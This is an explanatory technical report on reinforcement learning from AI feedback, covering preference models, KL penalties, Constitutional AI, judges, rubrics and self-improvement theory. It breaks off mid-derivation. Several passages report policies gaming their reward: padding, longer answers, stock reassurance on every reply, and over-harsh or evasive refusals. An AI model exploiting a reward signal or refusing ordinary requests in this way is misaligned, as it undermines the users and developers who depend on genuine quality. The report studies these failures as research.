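# Reinforcement learning from AI preference models, and whether its gains grow with model size

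## Background: preference models, rewards and the three sizes that can grow

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model on its own answers, using a language model's judgments of them as the reward. It descends from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind the first version of ChatGPT, in which people judge the answers. Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, which gave developers a reason to use a model instead. It is hard to say whether RLAIF helps more as models get larger, because one training run can involve three different models, each with its own size, and researchers use words like "gain" and "improvement" for different measurements.

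### The training loop

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that starts by switching a heater on and off at random. It receives one point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target, and over many attempts it learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold. A policy is the rule that maps a situation to an action.

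With a language model, the prompt is the situation, the whole written response is the action, and the model in training is the policy. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and training changes this probability. Unlike the thermostat, the model usually receives its reward once, after the last token, and its response has no later consequences to account for. It also starts out already able to write, having learned from a huge body of text. In most recipes, it has then learned from worked examples of good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning.

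In one round of training, the policy samples several responses to a prompt, a judge scores each of them, and an update makes the high-scoring responses more probable. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) sets out the main algorithms step by step. They differ mostly in what they compare a score with. Suppose four responses score 4, 2, 2 and 0. RLOO subtracts from each score the average of the other three, which gives +2.67, 0, 0 and −2.67. The update then makes the first response more probable and the last one less probable, and the middle two contribute nothing. GRPO, common in the training of reasoning models, subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the spread of the scores. PPO, the standard choice in early RLHF, also limits how far a single update can shift the probabilities. If all four responses had scored 2, the prompt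 would have provided no training signal for RLOO or GRPO.

### Scores from comparisons

No formula exists for scoring most of what people want from an assistant, so developers collect comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, points out that people often find it much easier to choose between two responses than to write an ideal one. A preference model, often called a reward model, is trained on such choices to score responses. To build one, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next token, with a layer that outputs a single number.

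The link between scores and choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(score A − score B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 point gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 points about 88%. Zeng and colleagues describe one way to derive the formula, which assumes that whoever compares two answers perceives the true score of each plus some random noise. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, the result is exactly the sigmoid.

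Training runs the formula backwards. For every recorded comparison the preference model scores both responses and pays a loss of

loss = −log sigmoid(score of the preferred response − score of the other)

If the preference model scores the preferred response 1 point above the other, the loss is 0.31, compared with 1.31 if the preferred response is 1 point below. Training reduces the average loss over many thousands of comparisons, which moves the scores towards values that make the recorded choices likely. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. A score of 3 therefore has no meaning alone, and the raw scores of two separately trained preference models are not comparable.

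*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, used held-out human choices to test whether a 1-point lead corresponds to winning 73% of the time. Preference models trained only on comparisons of helpfulness followed the curve closely, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly under-confident. For responses like those in the comparison data, a developer who sees the average score rise by a point therefore has some reason to expect people to choose the new answers about three times in four. This doesn't hold for responses unlike those in the data, and Bai and colleagues saw serious failures as training pushed towards much higher scores. They also conceded that they had no good reason to use the raw score as the reward. Earlier work had done so,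 and a reward that punished bad answers more heavily might have worked better.

### The KL penalty and best-of-N

A policy trained on the score alone can drift towards text that the preference model overrates. Liu and colleagues list the usual symptoms: repetition, padding, an exaggerated style. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

maximise: average score − β × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

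The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses the policy now writes, of the logarithm of the ratio between each response's current and original probabilities. It is zero if the policy has not changed. The coefficient β sets how heavily change is penalized. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, in practice, the score is given at the end of the response, while the penalty is spread over the tokens. A token whose probability has risen from 10% to 20% adds β × log 2, or about 0.69β, to the penalty.

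The objective has an exact solution, in which the probability of a response is proportional to its probability under the starting policy multiplied by e^(score/β). A one-point lead in score over another response therefore multiplies a response's odds against it by 2.7 when β is 1 and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. At 0.1, the preference model's scores almost entirely override the starting policy's probabilities.

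The penalty is standard in textbooks, but its effect in real training is less settled. Bai and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001, and the divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty rarely exceeded 0.1. They suspected it was unnecessary. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that it acted much like stopping training early, though they warned that this could depend on their settings. Several more recent groups have dropped it when training models to reason. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) defends it for policies that have already gone through supervised fine-tuning, where it kept training stable, but periodically resets the reference to a recent copy of the policy, because otherwise the penalty comes to dominate and the updates shrink.

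A judge can also improve answers without any training. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N responses to a prompt, the judge scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The divergence from ordinary sampling depends only on N and equals log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. Researchers like the method because it tests a judge without the complications of a training algorithm. It does not protect against a bad judge, because a larger N gives the policy more chances to write a response that the judge overrates. A given divergence also does not mean the same thing for best-of-N as for reinforcement learning, since Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more of it.

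### People or models as the source of the labels

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the classic RLHF recipe, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT. OpenAI fine-tuned a model on demonstrations, trained a preference model on human comparisons, then trained the policy against the preference model with PPO. Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the usual measure of its size) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, which was an early hint that quality does not depend on size alone.

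RLAIF uses the same training process, but an AI model makes the comparisons instead of people. An influential early example was Constitutional AI, Anthropic's 2022 method in which a model compares answers using written principles. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. Liu and colleagues describe RLAIF statistically as replacing a human's probability of preferring answer A to answer B with an AI's. The results then depend on how closely the two probabilities match and how optimisation acts on the differences. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers often reward correctness directly rather than using preferences. Lambert treats preference training as one of several training stages.

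### Three sizes

Lee and colleagues' main experiment includes all three models whose size might matter. The labeller, Google's PaLM 2 Large, compared pairs of answers. The preference model, the much smaller PaLM 2 Extra-Small, learned to predict the labeller's choices. The policy, another Extra-Small model, was trained on the preference model's predictions rather than directly on the labeller's choices. Lee and colleagues call training a preference model on AI labels a form of distillation, meaning the transfer of a larger model's behaviour into a smaller one.

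"Use a bigger model" could mean enlarging the labeller, the preference model or the policy. A bigger labeller may give better labels, but the preference model must be able to reproduce them. A bigger preference model may capture finer distinctions in the labels, along with any noise. A bigger policy starts from better answers, which leaves less to correct, but it may also find the preference model's errors faster. Some designs merge two of these roles. In a variant that Lee and colleagues call direct-RLAIF, an off-the-shelf model scores each response during training, replacing both the large-scale labelling and the preference model. In this report, a "judge" is any model that evaluates responses, whether its verdict becomes a label or a reward.

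Experiments differ in which sizes they vary. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) varied the sizes of the judge and the policy separately. Bai and colleagues ran two series of experiments across seven model sizes. They trained every policy against the same large preference model in the first series, and against a preference model of its own size in the second. Both models grow together in the second series, so a trend in the results could come from either.

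| Experiment | Source of the labels | Preference model or judge | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, first series | People | 52B | 13M to 52B |
| Bai and colleagues, second series | People | Same size as the policy | 13M to 52B |
| Gao and colleagues | A 6B preference model | 3M to 3B | 1.2B and 6B |
| Lee and colleagues, main experiment | PaLM 2 Large | PaLM 2 Extra-Small | PaLM 2 Extra-Small |
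| Raychev and colleagues | A 32B judge | 0.6B to 14B | 0.6B to 8B |

(M and B stand for millions and billions of parameters.)

The preference model can also be larger than the policy. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) pairs a single 7B policy with preference models of up to 72B. The policy tended to raise its score by writing longer answers when trained with the 7B preference model, but response lengths stayed much more stable with the 72B one.

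### Three meanings of gain

Accuracy is the easiest to measure because it requires no policy training. It is the share of answer pairs that a judge ranks in the same order as some reference, usually human labels or a stronger model. A second measurement is how much the policy improves with training, based on human choices or test scores. Improvement and absolute score can move in opposite directions as the policy grows. Gao and colleagues' 6B policy, for example, scored higher than their 1.2B policy but improved less.

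Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that a preference model's accuracy need not predict how much it improves a policy. A preference model could rank every pair correctly but give nearly the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to write, leaving the policy almost nothing to learn from. They proved a lower bound on the time the reward takes to rise by a given amount, and this bound increases as the variance of the scores falls. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the bound is ten times higher. They also showed that a perfectly accurate preference model can train a policy more slowly than a very inaccurate one. That proof assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible response, but experiments with models of up to 8B parameters supported the general point. Since the variance depends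 on which answers the policy tends to write, a preference model that works well for training one policy can work poorly for another.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) found that accuracy on its benchmark predicted best-of-N results well, but that the outcome of RLHF also depended on whether the policy and the preference model came from the same family of models. The benefit of a larger preference model can also depend on the test. In *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), policies trained with a 32B preference model beat those trained with a 9B one on mathematics, science and coding questions, but the policies trained with the 9B model did clearly better on AlignBench, a test of open-ended answers.

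In creative writing, Raychev and colleagues found that judges that wrote out their reasoning before a verdict were more accurate at every size than judges that answered directly, but the direct judges trained policies that reached a higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. The 32B model used to measure quality was itself a direct judge, so it may share their biases. When a different model compared a sample of the stories, it chose those from the direct judges' policies in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to show which policies were better.

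The last kind of gain is in how long training can usefully continue. As training goes on, the judge's score usually keeps rising, but past some point true quality starts to fall, which is called over-optimisation. A better judge might delay that point, so a developer could train for longer, even if early progress looked the same. Bai and colleagues looked for the point by splitting their human comparisons in half and training a preference model on each half. They used one model to train the policy and the other to check it. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples and then diverged. Larger preference models were more robust than smaller ones.

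Policy size can also affect when performance peaks. When Raychev and colleagues trained four policies with a 4B reasoning judge, the two smallest were still near their best when training ended at about 460 steps. The 4B policy peaked around step 320 and the 8B policy around step 130. The 8B policy reached the highest peak but was the first to decline, so whether it gained more than the smaller policies depends on when training stops.

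## How a language model's judgments are turned into a reward

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which Anthropic published in December 2022, gave the first full method for RLAIF. Its goal was to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. People wrote a short list of principles and a few solved examples, and a language model compared the answers. The reward combined these comparisons with human labels for helpfulness. The models are now obsolete, but many newer methods keep the pipeline and replace one part of it.

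### The Constitutional AI pipeline

Before reinforcement learning, Anthropic needed a policy that already gave fairly harmless answers. A model trained only for helpfulness answered prompts written to provoke bad behaviour, criticised its answers using a principle and rewrote them. Anthropic then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers. The fine-tuned model became the starting policy and also wrote the responses that the labeller compared. Bai and colleagues suspected that using one model for both helps, because the preference model then learns from text similar to what the policy writes, at least early in reinforcement learning.

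The reinforcement learning stage had five steps:

1. The starting policy writes two responses to a prompt meant to provoke harm.
2. A program draws one of 16 written principles at random. One of them favours whatever a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to say.
3. The labeller, a separate pretrained language model, receives the conversation, the principle and the two responses, laid out as a multiple-choice question with options (A) and (B). A few solved examples come before the question.
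4. A program reads off the probabilities that the labeller assigns to (A) and (B) as the next piece of text, and rescales them to add up to 1. The result is a soft label.
5. A preference model learns to predict the soft labels, and the policy trains against the preference model exactly as in RLHF.

The labeller compared the harmlessness of one pair of responses for each of 182,831 prompts. People wrote 42,496 of these prompts, and a language model wrote the rest. The preference model learned from these comparisons and from 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. The policy then trained on a pool of about 1.3 million prompts, and the labeller did not score its answers.

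The random draw in step 2 makes the preference model average over principles. Suppose one principle leads to a label of 0.9 for a certain kind of pair, and another leads to 0.5. The preference model has no access to the principle behind a label, so its best prediction is the average, 0.7. Bai and colleagues found that mixing principles made the preference model notably more robust than using the same one throughout, but this was an impression, and they gave no figures.

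### Soft, hard and clamped labels

Suppose the labeller gives (A) a log-probability of −0.5 and (B) a log-probability of −1.5. The probabilities are 0.61 and 0.22, and the remaining 0.17 belongs to other continuations. Dividing 0.61 by the sum of the two gives a label of 0.73 in favour of A. For a label p and a score gap d between A and B, the preference model's loss is

loss = −p × log sigmoid(d) − (1 − p) × log sigmoid(−d)

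The loss is lowest when sigmoid(d) equals p, where d is the difference in reward between the two responses and p is the labeller's probability that the first is better. A label of 0.73 therefore corresponds to a reward difference of about 1.0, which is also the difference between the labeller's log-probabilities for the two choices. A more confident label trains the reward model towards a larger difference.

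A hard label records the same comparison as a win for A, with p equal to 1. The loss then keeps falling as the gap between the scores grows, so no finite gap minimizes it, and a narrow win counts as much as an obvious one. Bai and colleagues got much better results from soft labels. They suspected this was because the labeller was fairly well calibrated. On Anthropic's test questions, options it gave a 73% probability were correct about that often.

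In one variant of the method, a model trained for helpfulness reasoned step by step in writing before choosing a letter, which made its probabilities poorly calibrated. The reasoning usually stated which response was better, so the probability of the matching letter came out close to 1 even in doubtful cases. A pair that should have been labeled 0.73 might get 0.97, which corresponds to a gap of 3.5. Anthropic therefore clamped the labels, moving any value outside a fixed range to the nearest end of it. A range of 20% to 80% improved results slightly and a range of 40% to 60% improved them further, so Anthropic used the narrower range for its main results. Clamping to that range changes 0.97 to 0.60 and shrinks the gap to 0.4.

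Bai and colleagues reported that policies trained without clamping gave more extreme responses, but they did not derive the effect. It follows from the KL-penalised objective, whose exact solution multiplies the odds of one response over another by e^(d/β), where d is the difference in their rewards and β is the weight on the KL penalty.

| Label | Score gap d | Change in odds at β = 1 | Change in odds at β = 0.1 |
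|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.4 | × 1.5 | × 58 |
| 0.73 | 1.0 | × 2.7 | × 22,000 |
| 0.80 | 1.4 | × 4 | × 1 million |
| 0.97 | 3.5 | × 32 | × 10^15 |

The starting policy might write an unusually preachy reply once in 10,000 attempts, and the labeller might prefer it to the ordinary reply. With β at 0.1 and a clamped label, the preachy reply would still make up only about 0.6% of responses in the exact solution. With a label of 0.97, it would make up nearly all of them. Real training stops well before it reaches the exact solution, but it shifts the policy in the same direction.

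Clamping also discards information, since 0.61 and 0.99 both become 0.60. This matters little if the confidence was meaningless to begin with. In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) analysed a similar method, label smoothing, which moves a fraction ε of the probability from the winner to the loser. They showed that this adds a penalty of ε × d to the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, where d is the gap between the two rewards. Their setting of ε = 0.1 turns a plain win into a label of 0.9, which corresponds to a gap of 2.2. Clamping a confident label to 0.60 is the same as smoothing a plain win with ε = 0.4.

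How much clamping matters depends on the training algorithm. GRPO divides scores by their spread within a group, so shrinking every gap between scores by the same factor would leave its updates unchanged. Clamping can therefore change GRPO's updates only by shrinking some gaps more than others.

### The outcome with human raters

Anthropic tested its 52B policies in open-ended conversations. At each turn a crowdworker saw replies from two models and chose one, and Anthropic converted the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. The tests covered 24 model snapshots, with 8,135 comparisons for harmlessness and 10,274 for helpfulness. The policies trained on AI labels were clearly more harmless than those trained on human labels, and only slightly less helpful. They almost never gave evasive answers, whereas Anthropic's earlier assistant often answered sensitive questions with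 a stock refusal. When the labeling model wrote out its reasoning first, the resulting policy was slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

The comparison with human labels was uneven. Anthropic had told the raters to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. The human harmlessness labels came from an earlier project whose workers had no such instruction and probably rewarded evasion. The human-feedback policy was therefore trained on one standard and tested on another. It also started from a plain pretrained model, while the AI-feedback policy started from the model fine-tuned on rewritten answers. The experiment is good evidence that AI labels can produce a policy people like, but much weaker evidence that they are better than human labels collected under the same instructions. Lee and colleagues later set out to make that comparison.

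Policies trained for too long answered harmful prompts too harshly, or attached stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies. One policy, asked whether white people are superior to other races, correctly rejected the idea and then assured the questioner of their own worth. Responses with warm phrases probably won many of the labelled comparisons, which would have taught the preference model to reward those phrases on any prompt and the policy to add them everywhere.

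Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting some principles to discourage accusatory or over-reactive answers. Bai and colleagues thought that rewriting principles, mixing them and softening the labels all improved behaviour, but they judged the benefits by reading samples. Editing a principle is easier than collecting thousands of new human labels to change what is rewarded.

### Scoring each response during training

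The labeller in Constitutional AI influences the policy only through the preference model. In Lee and colleagues' direct-RLAIF, the judge reads each new response itself and rates it from 1 to 10. Its prompt describes the task and the two ends of the scale, then gives the text and the response, and ends with the word "SCORE:". The judge doesn't need to write anything. A program reads the probability of each of the ten possible scores, rescales the ten probabilities to add up to 1 and takes the weighted average:

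score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

Suppose a judge gives one summary a 20% chance of a 6, 50% of a 7 and 30% of an 8. The score is 7.1. If a second summary has the chances of 6 and 8 the other way round, its score is 6.9. A judge that reported only its most likely rating would give both a 7, and the difference would be lost. Lee and colleagues finally rescale the score to run from −1 to 1. If the rescaling is linear, 7.1 becomes 0.36. (An endogenous reward does without the rating question too, and uses the probabilities that a model already assigns to the response itself.)

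Labelling costs arise at different points in the two designs. With distillation, the labeller reads each pair only before training, so a developer can afford to use a very large model. Lee and colleagues estimate that labelling a pair of summaries costs about $0.06 at GPT-4's 2023 prices, compared with $0.67 for a human label. The model reads an 830-token prompt twice, once with the summaries in each order, and writes about 61 tokens of reasoning each time. Averaging the results from the two orders reduces the labeller's bias towards whichever position it favours. At those rates, a set of labels as large as Anthropic's would cost about $11,000 from the model and $122,000 from people.

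Direct scoring requires running the judge on every response the policy writes. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 responses to each prompt in sets of about 20,000 prompts, so a single pass through a set required about 320,000 judgments. To save computing, Lee and colleagues replaced PaLM 2 Large with Extra-Small when the judge had to score responses directly. With a fixed amount of computing, developers can therefore use either a large labeller to train a smaller preference model, or a smaller judge to score the policy's responses directly.

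Direct scoring avoids the problem of a preference model becoming stale. A preference model usually learns from responses that the starting policy wrote, and as the policy changes, its new responses look less and less like them. Developers can periodically collect fresh comparisons and retrain the preference model, but this takes time. An off-the-shelf judge does not depend on the starting policy's responses, so it does not go out of date in this way, though it can still be wrong about new kinds of responses. Lee and colleagues thought this was one reason why human raters rated direct scoring as good as or better than distillation.

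### Judges that write before they score

Since 2025, developers have used more of a language model's abilities as a judge. Some have it state in words which response it prefers, some train it to reason before judging, and some give it a rubric, a list of criteria written for the particular prompt. These designs differ considerably in cost.

| Method | What the judge outputs | How the judge is trained | Work per scored response |
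|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar preference model | One number | On comparisons | One reading, no writing |
| Direct scoring | Probabilities of the scores 1 to 10 | No extra training | One reading, no writing |
| Generative preference model | Probability of "A" or "B" | On comparisons | Two readings, plus a reference response for the prompt |
| Reasoning judge | Reasoning, then a verdict or score | Fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on pairs with a known winner | Written reasoning for each vote |
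| Rubric, criteria judged separately | A yes or no for each criterion | Often no extra training, but another model writes the rubrics | One verdict per criterion, often 7 to 20 |

A generative preference model keeps the layer that predicts the next token and learns to output "A" or "B" after reading a pair of responses. Wang and colleagues trained GRAM in two stages. The model first learned to write two different responses to a prompt, which requires no preference labels, and then learned from labelled pairs to choose between responses. In a preliminary test, a generative model was less accurate than an ordinary scalar model on data like the training set, but more accurate on unfamiliar data. Accuracy on unfamiliar data matters because reinforcement learning keeps producing unfamiliar text.

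Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each response, but a preference judgment only compares two responses. Comparing every pair among 16 responses would take 120 comparisons, or 240 if each pair is judged in both orders. GRAM instead compares each response with a single reference response, in both orders, and uses the average of its two probabilities of winning as the reward. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, for example, give a reward of 0.75. A drawback of this formula is that once the policy nearly always beats the reference, its rewards are all close to 1 and differ little between a good response and a better one.

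Reasoning judges write an analysis before giving a verdict. They are hard to train because most preference data records which response won but not why. *GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a second model that takes a labelled pair and writes a justification for the label. The researchers trained this model on about 40,500 examples with explanations, used it to explain a million labelled pairs, and trained the judge on those explanations. The judge then labelled 1.5 million more pairs over three rounds, and the second model explained these labels too. To limit the spread of mistakes, the researchers took majority votes and discarded the judge's low-confidence labels.

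A justification written to fit a known answer may not teach a model to find the answer. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a related problem from the building of DeepSeek's judge, DeepSeek-GRM. When the prompt revealed the better response, the judge sometimes took a shortcut to it in writing its critique, especially on reasoning tasks.

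Reinforcement learning can train a judge without example explanations, because it rewards the verdict and lets the judge find its own reasoning. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained judges on 22,000 artificial pairs of responses with a known winner. For ordinary requests, the losing response was a model's answer to a distorted version of the request; for mathematics, it was a wrong solution. The judge earned a reward of 1 only if it chose the winner whichever response came first, which discouraged it from favouring a position. Another version scored one response at a time from 0 to 10 and was rewarded if the winner scored higher. Its scores can be used directly as rewards, although it was never shown a correct absolute score.

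DeepSeek-GRM writes its own principles for each prompt, critiques the responses, and scores each one from 1 to 10. In training, it receives a reward of +1 if the best response gets the highest score and −1 otherwise. In a preliminary test on difficult chat comparisons, the accuracy of an untrained 27B model rose from 59.1% to 64.0% when it used its own principles, and to 68.0% when it used principles written by GPT-4o. However, the researchers had kept only the GPT-4o principles that led to the right verdict, so the 68.0% figure shows what good principles could do if they could be recognised in advance.

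Because a reasoning judge can write a different analysis each time, a developer can also sample several judgments and add up the scores. Scalar models gain nothing from this, since they return the same number every time. With DeepSeek-GRM, average performance over several benchmarks rose from 67.9 with one sampled judgment to 70.6 with eight and 71.0 with 32. A single judgment made without random sampling scored 69.9, so 32 votes improved on it by only 1.1 points. Using a scalar model to discard the less reliable half of the 32 judgments raised the average to 72.8. J1 gained between 0.8 and 1.5 points on one benchmark from 32 votes. But when Lee and colleagues averaged 16 sampled lines of reasoning, their labeller's agreement with people fell from 78.0% to as low as 72.8%. Their labeller had no special training as a judge, and they suspected that random sampling produced worse reasoning.

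All these figures measure accuracy at judging. Liu and colleagues left the use of DeepSeek-GRM in reinforcement learning to future work, and Raychev and colleagues' creative-writing experiments show that a more accurate reasoning judge may not train a better policy. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) describes a hybrid in which one model writes criteria, evaluations and scores for a set of responses, and a scalar model then reads the whole text. The scalar model computes a reward from its internal state just before each written score, so rewards aren't limited to the few round numbers that judges tend to write.

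### Rubrics

Constitutional AI applied the same 16 principles to every harmful prompt. A rubric is specific to one prompt: an answer to a question about chest pain might have to recommend urgent care and avoid a confident diagnosis. In the form set out in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model decides whether each criterion holds, and every criterion has a positive or negative weight. The reward is

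reward = (weights of desired criteria met + sizes of the weights of faults avoided) / (sum of the sizes of all weights)

Suppose recommending urgent care has a weight of 5, explaining the warning signs 3, and giving a confident diagnosis −2. A response that recommends urgent care, leaves out the warning signs and makes no diagnosis earns (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. An empty response earns 0.2 because it makes no diagnosis. The policy then trains with GRPO, so a bonus that every response receives has no effect.

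Gunjal and colleagues had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt in medicine and science, using a reference answer as a guide. They compared a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion with a method that takes less compute, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10. The single rating gave the best results overall. They found fixed weights hard to tune, though a weighted sum makes it easier to see why a response got its score. A generic list of criteria applied to every prompt did worse because it missed what particular questions required.

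In one of their experiments, 7B policies trained on medical questions and then took HealthBench, a test that uses rubrics written by doctors:

| Information given to the judge | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Prompt and response only | 23.9% |
| Also a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Also a rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Also a rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
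| Also a rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Either a reference answer or a rubric, used alone, produced about two-thirds of the improvement. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from giving the judge more information, whatever its format. The main HealthBench results also favour rubrics because GPT-4o mini both supplied the rewards and graded the final answers. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test where this overlap matters much less, the best rubric method beat direct scoring by 7% in relative terms, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

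Some criteria don't require a judge. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a language model only for criteria that depend on meaning, and leaves those that a program can check, such as a date or a list of items, to a program. Rubrics can also add to a reward for correct answers. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work that penalised faulty steps in mathematical solutions whose final answers were right, and other work in which combining checkable and rubric rewards did better than using either alone.

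Rubrics add a fourth model whose size can matter, the one that writes the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues used stronger models to write their rubrics than to apply them, and several frontier models drafted the criteria in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*. As with a large labeller, the stronger model runs only once per prompt, while a smaller judge scores every response. Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics made judges of every size more accurate and helped the smallest most, so a good rubric can partly make up for a judge's small size.

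## Theory: when a model's own judgments can improve it

When the same network writes and judges the answers, no new information enters the training loop. The data-processing inequality from information theory implies that a model can't create information about the right answers by reprocessing its own output. Yet several groups have reported that models improve this way. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) proposed that a model may be better at recognising a good answer than at producing one, and that training can close part of this gap. They call this process sharpening because it concentrates probability on answers the model already rates highly. Much of the later theory builds on this explanation.

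### Sharpening

Choosing the most likely token at every step does not always produce the most likely reply. Suppose a model starts its reply with "Yes" 60% of the time and "No" 40% of the time. If "Yes" has ten equally likely continuations, each full reply has a probability of 6%. If "No" has one continuation with a probability of 90%, that full reply has a probability of 36%. Choosing the most likely token each time produces one of the 6% replies. Finding the most likely reply is NP-hard in the worst case, as Huang and colleagues show, but computing the probability of a finished reply takes only one pass through the model.

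Their framework allows any score that a model can give its own answers, including a verdict from a judging prompt. Their theorems, however, cover only the log-probability of the whole response. With that as the reward, and the usual KL penalty with coefficient β, the exact solution is

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + 1/β)

If a model gives two possible answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, sharpening with β = 1 (an exponent of 2) raises the first to 69%, and β = 0.1 (an exponent of 11) raises it to 99%. This happens whether the first answer is right or wrong, so sharpening helps only where the model's most probable answers tend to be good.

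The number of samples needed for self-improvement depends on how often the starting model already produces the answer it rates highest. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient, the average over prompts of 1 divided by that answer's probability. If the probability is 1% on every prompt, the coefficient is 100, and finding the answer takes about 100 samples per prompt. They proved that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed grows with this coefficient for every method that only samples responses and looks up their probabilities. Fine-tuning on the best of N samples comes close to the minimum. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses can sometimes need fewer samples.

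Some evidence supports the premise that more probable answers are better. Across seven models and six tasks, choosing the most probable of 50 sampled responses often beat choosing the most probable token at each step. On a set of maths problems, one small model, Phi-3.5-Mini, assigned noticeably higher probability to its correct answers than to its incorrect ones.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analysed a reward based on voting. The policy answers a question several times, and a response earns 1 if its final answer matches the most common one. They proved that if the majority answer never changes and every update raises its share, the policy ends up giving the initial majority answer every time. They also trained a small model separately on each of 25 maths problems, using a reward for confidence. Its top answer changed from right to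 wrong or from wrong to right on only three problems. On the other 22, training only made the model more confident in the answer it already favoured.

How training on some problems affects others is harder to predict. He and colleagues also trained on six problems where the highest-rated answer was mostly wrong, and the model still learned to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong. Training on some problems can also make the model worse at others. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes the eventual collapse of such training to coupling between problems.

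A gain after self-training does not prove that the model's judgments were informative. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, describes experiments in which random rewards substantially improved mathematical reasoning, apparently by bringing out useful habits from pretraining, such as reasoning in code. It also cites work in which long training with periodic resets produced strategies the original model lacked. Researchers therefore still disagree about whether reinforcement learning only draws out existing abilities.

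### The endogenous reward

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, arrived at almost the same reward by a different route. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from the behaviour of an expert on the assumption that the expert acts well. Here the expert is whoever wrote the training text, each token is an action, and the state is the text so far. The derivation has five steps:

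1. A language model computes a number, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The probability of a token is proportional to e^(logit/α), where α is a temperature.
2. Entropy-regularised reinforcement learning pays the policy a bonus for staying random. Its optimal policy has the same form, with a quantity called the soft Q-function in place of the logit. Q(state, token) is the reward for choosing the token plus the value of the state that follows.
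3. The inverse method looks for the Q-function that makes the expert's text most probable. Next-token training looks for the logits that do the same, so the trained model's logits are a valid soft Q-function.
4. The value of a state is V(state) = α log Σ e^(Q/α), summed over all possible next tokens. Subtracting the value of the next state from Q leaves the reward for the token alone, an operation known as the inverse soft Bellman operator:

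   reward = Q(state, token) − V(next state) = α log P(token) + V(state) − V(next state)

5. Over a whole response, each intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and the value after the last token is zero. The sum is

   total reward = α log P(response given prompt) + V(prompt)

As a check, take α = 1 and a response of two tokens with log-probabilities of −0.5 and −1. Suppose the value goes from 5 at the prompt to 3 after the first token and 0 at the end. The token rewards are 1.5 and 2, and their total of 3.5 equals −1.5 + 5.

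Li and colleagues call this the endogenous reward. The prompt term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it has no effect under RLOO or GRPO, leaving only the log-probability that Huang and colleagues used.

The formula also covers a simple kind of AI judge. If a developer shows a model an answer, asks whether it is correct and uses the log-probability of "Yes" as the reward, then "Yes" is the response in the formula. This is the closest the derivation comes to ordinary RLAIF, but it now assumes that the model can predict what a reliable judge would reply, which is a different skill from predicting good answers.

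### The error bound and its assumption

Li and colleagues also proved that training on the endogenous reward improves a bound on the policy's error. Let H be the length of a response in tokens. Let the fit error be the largest difference, over all contexts and tokens, between the model's log-probability and the expert's. Leaving out constants, the results are

shortfall of the original model ≤ H² × fit error

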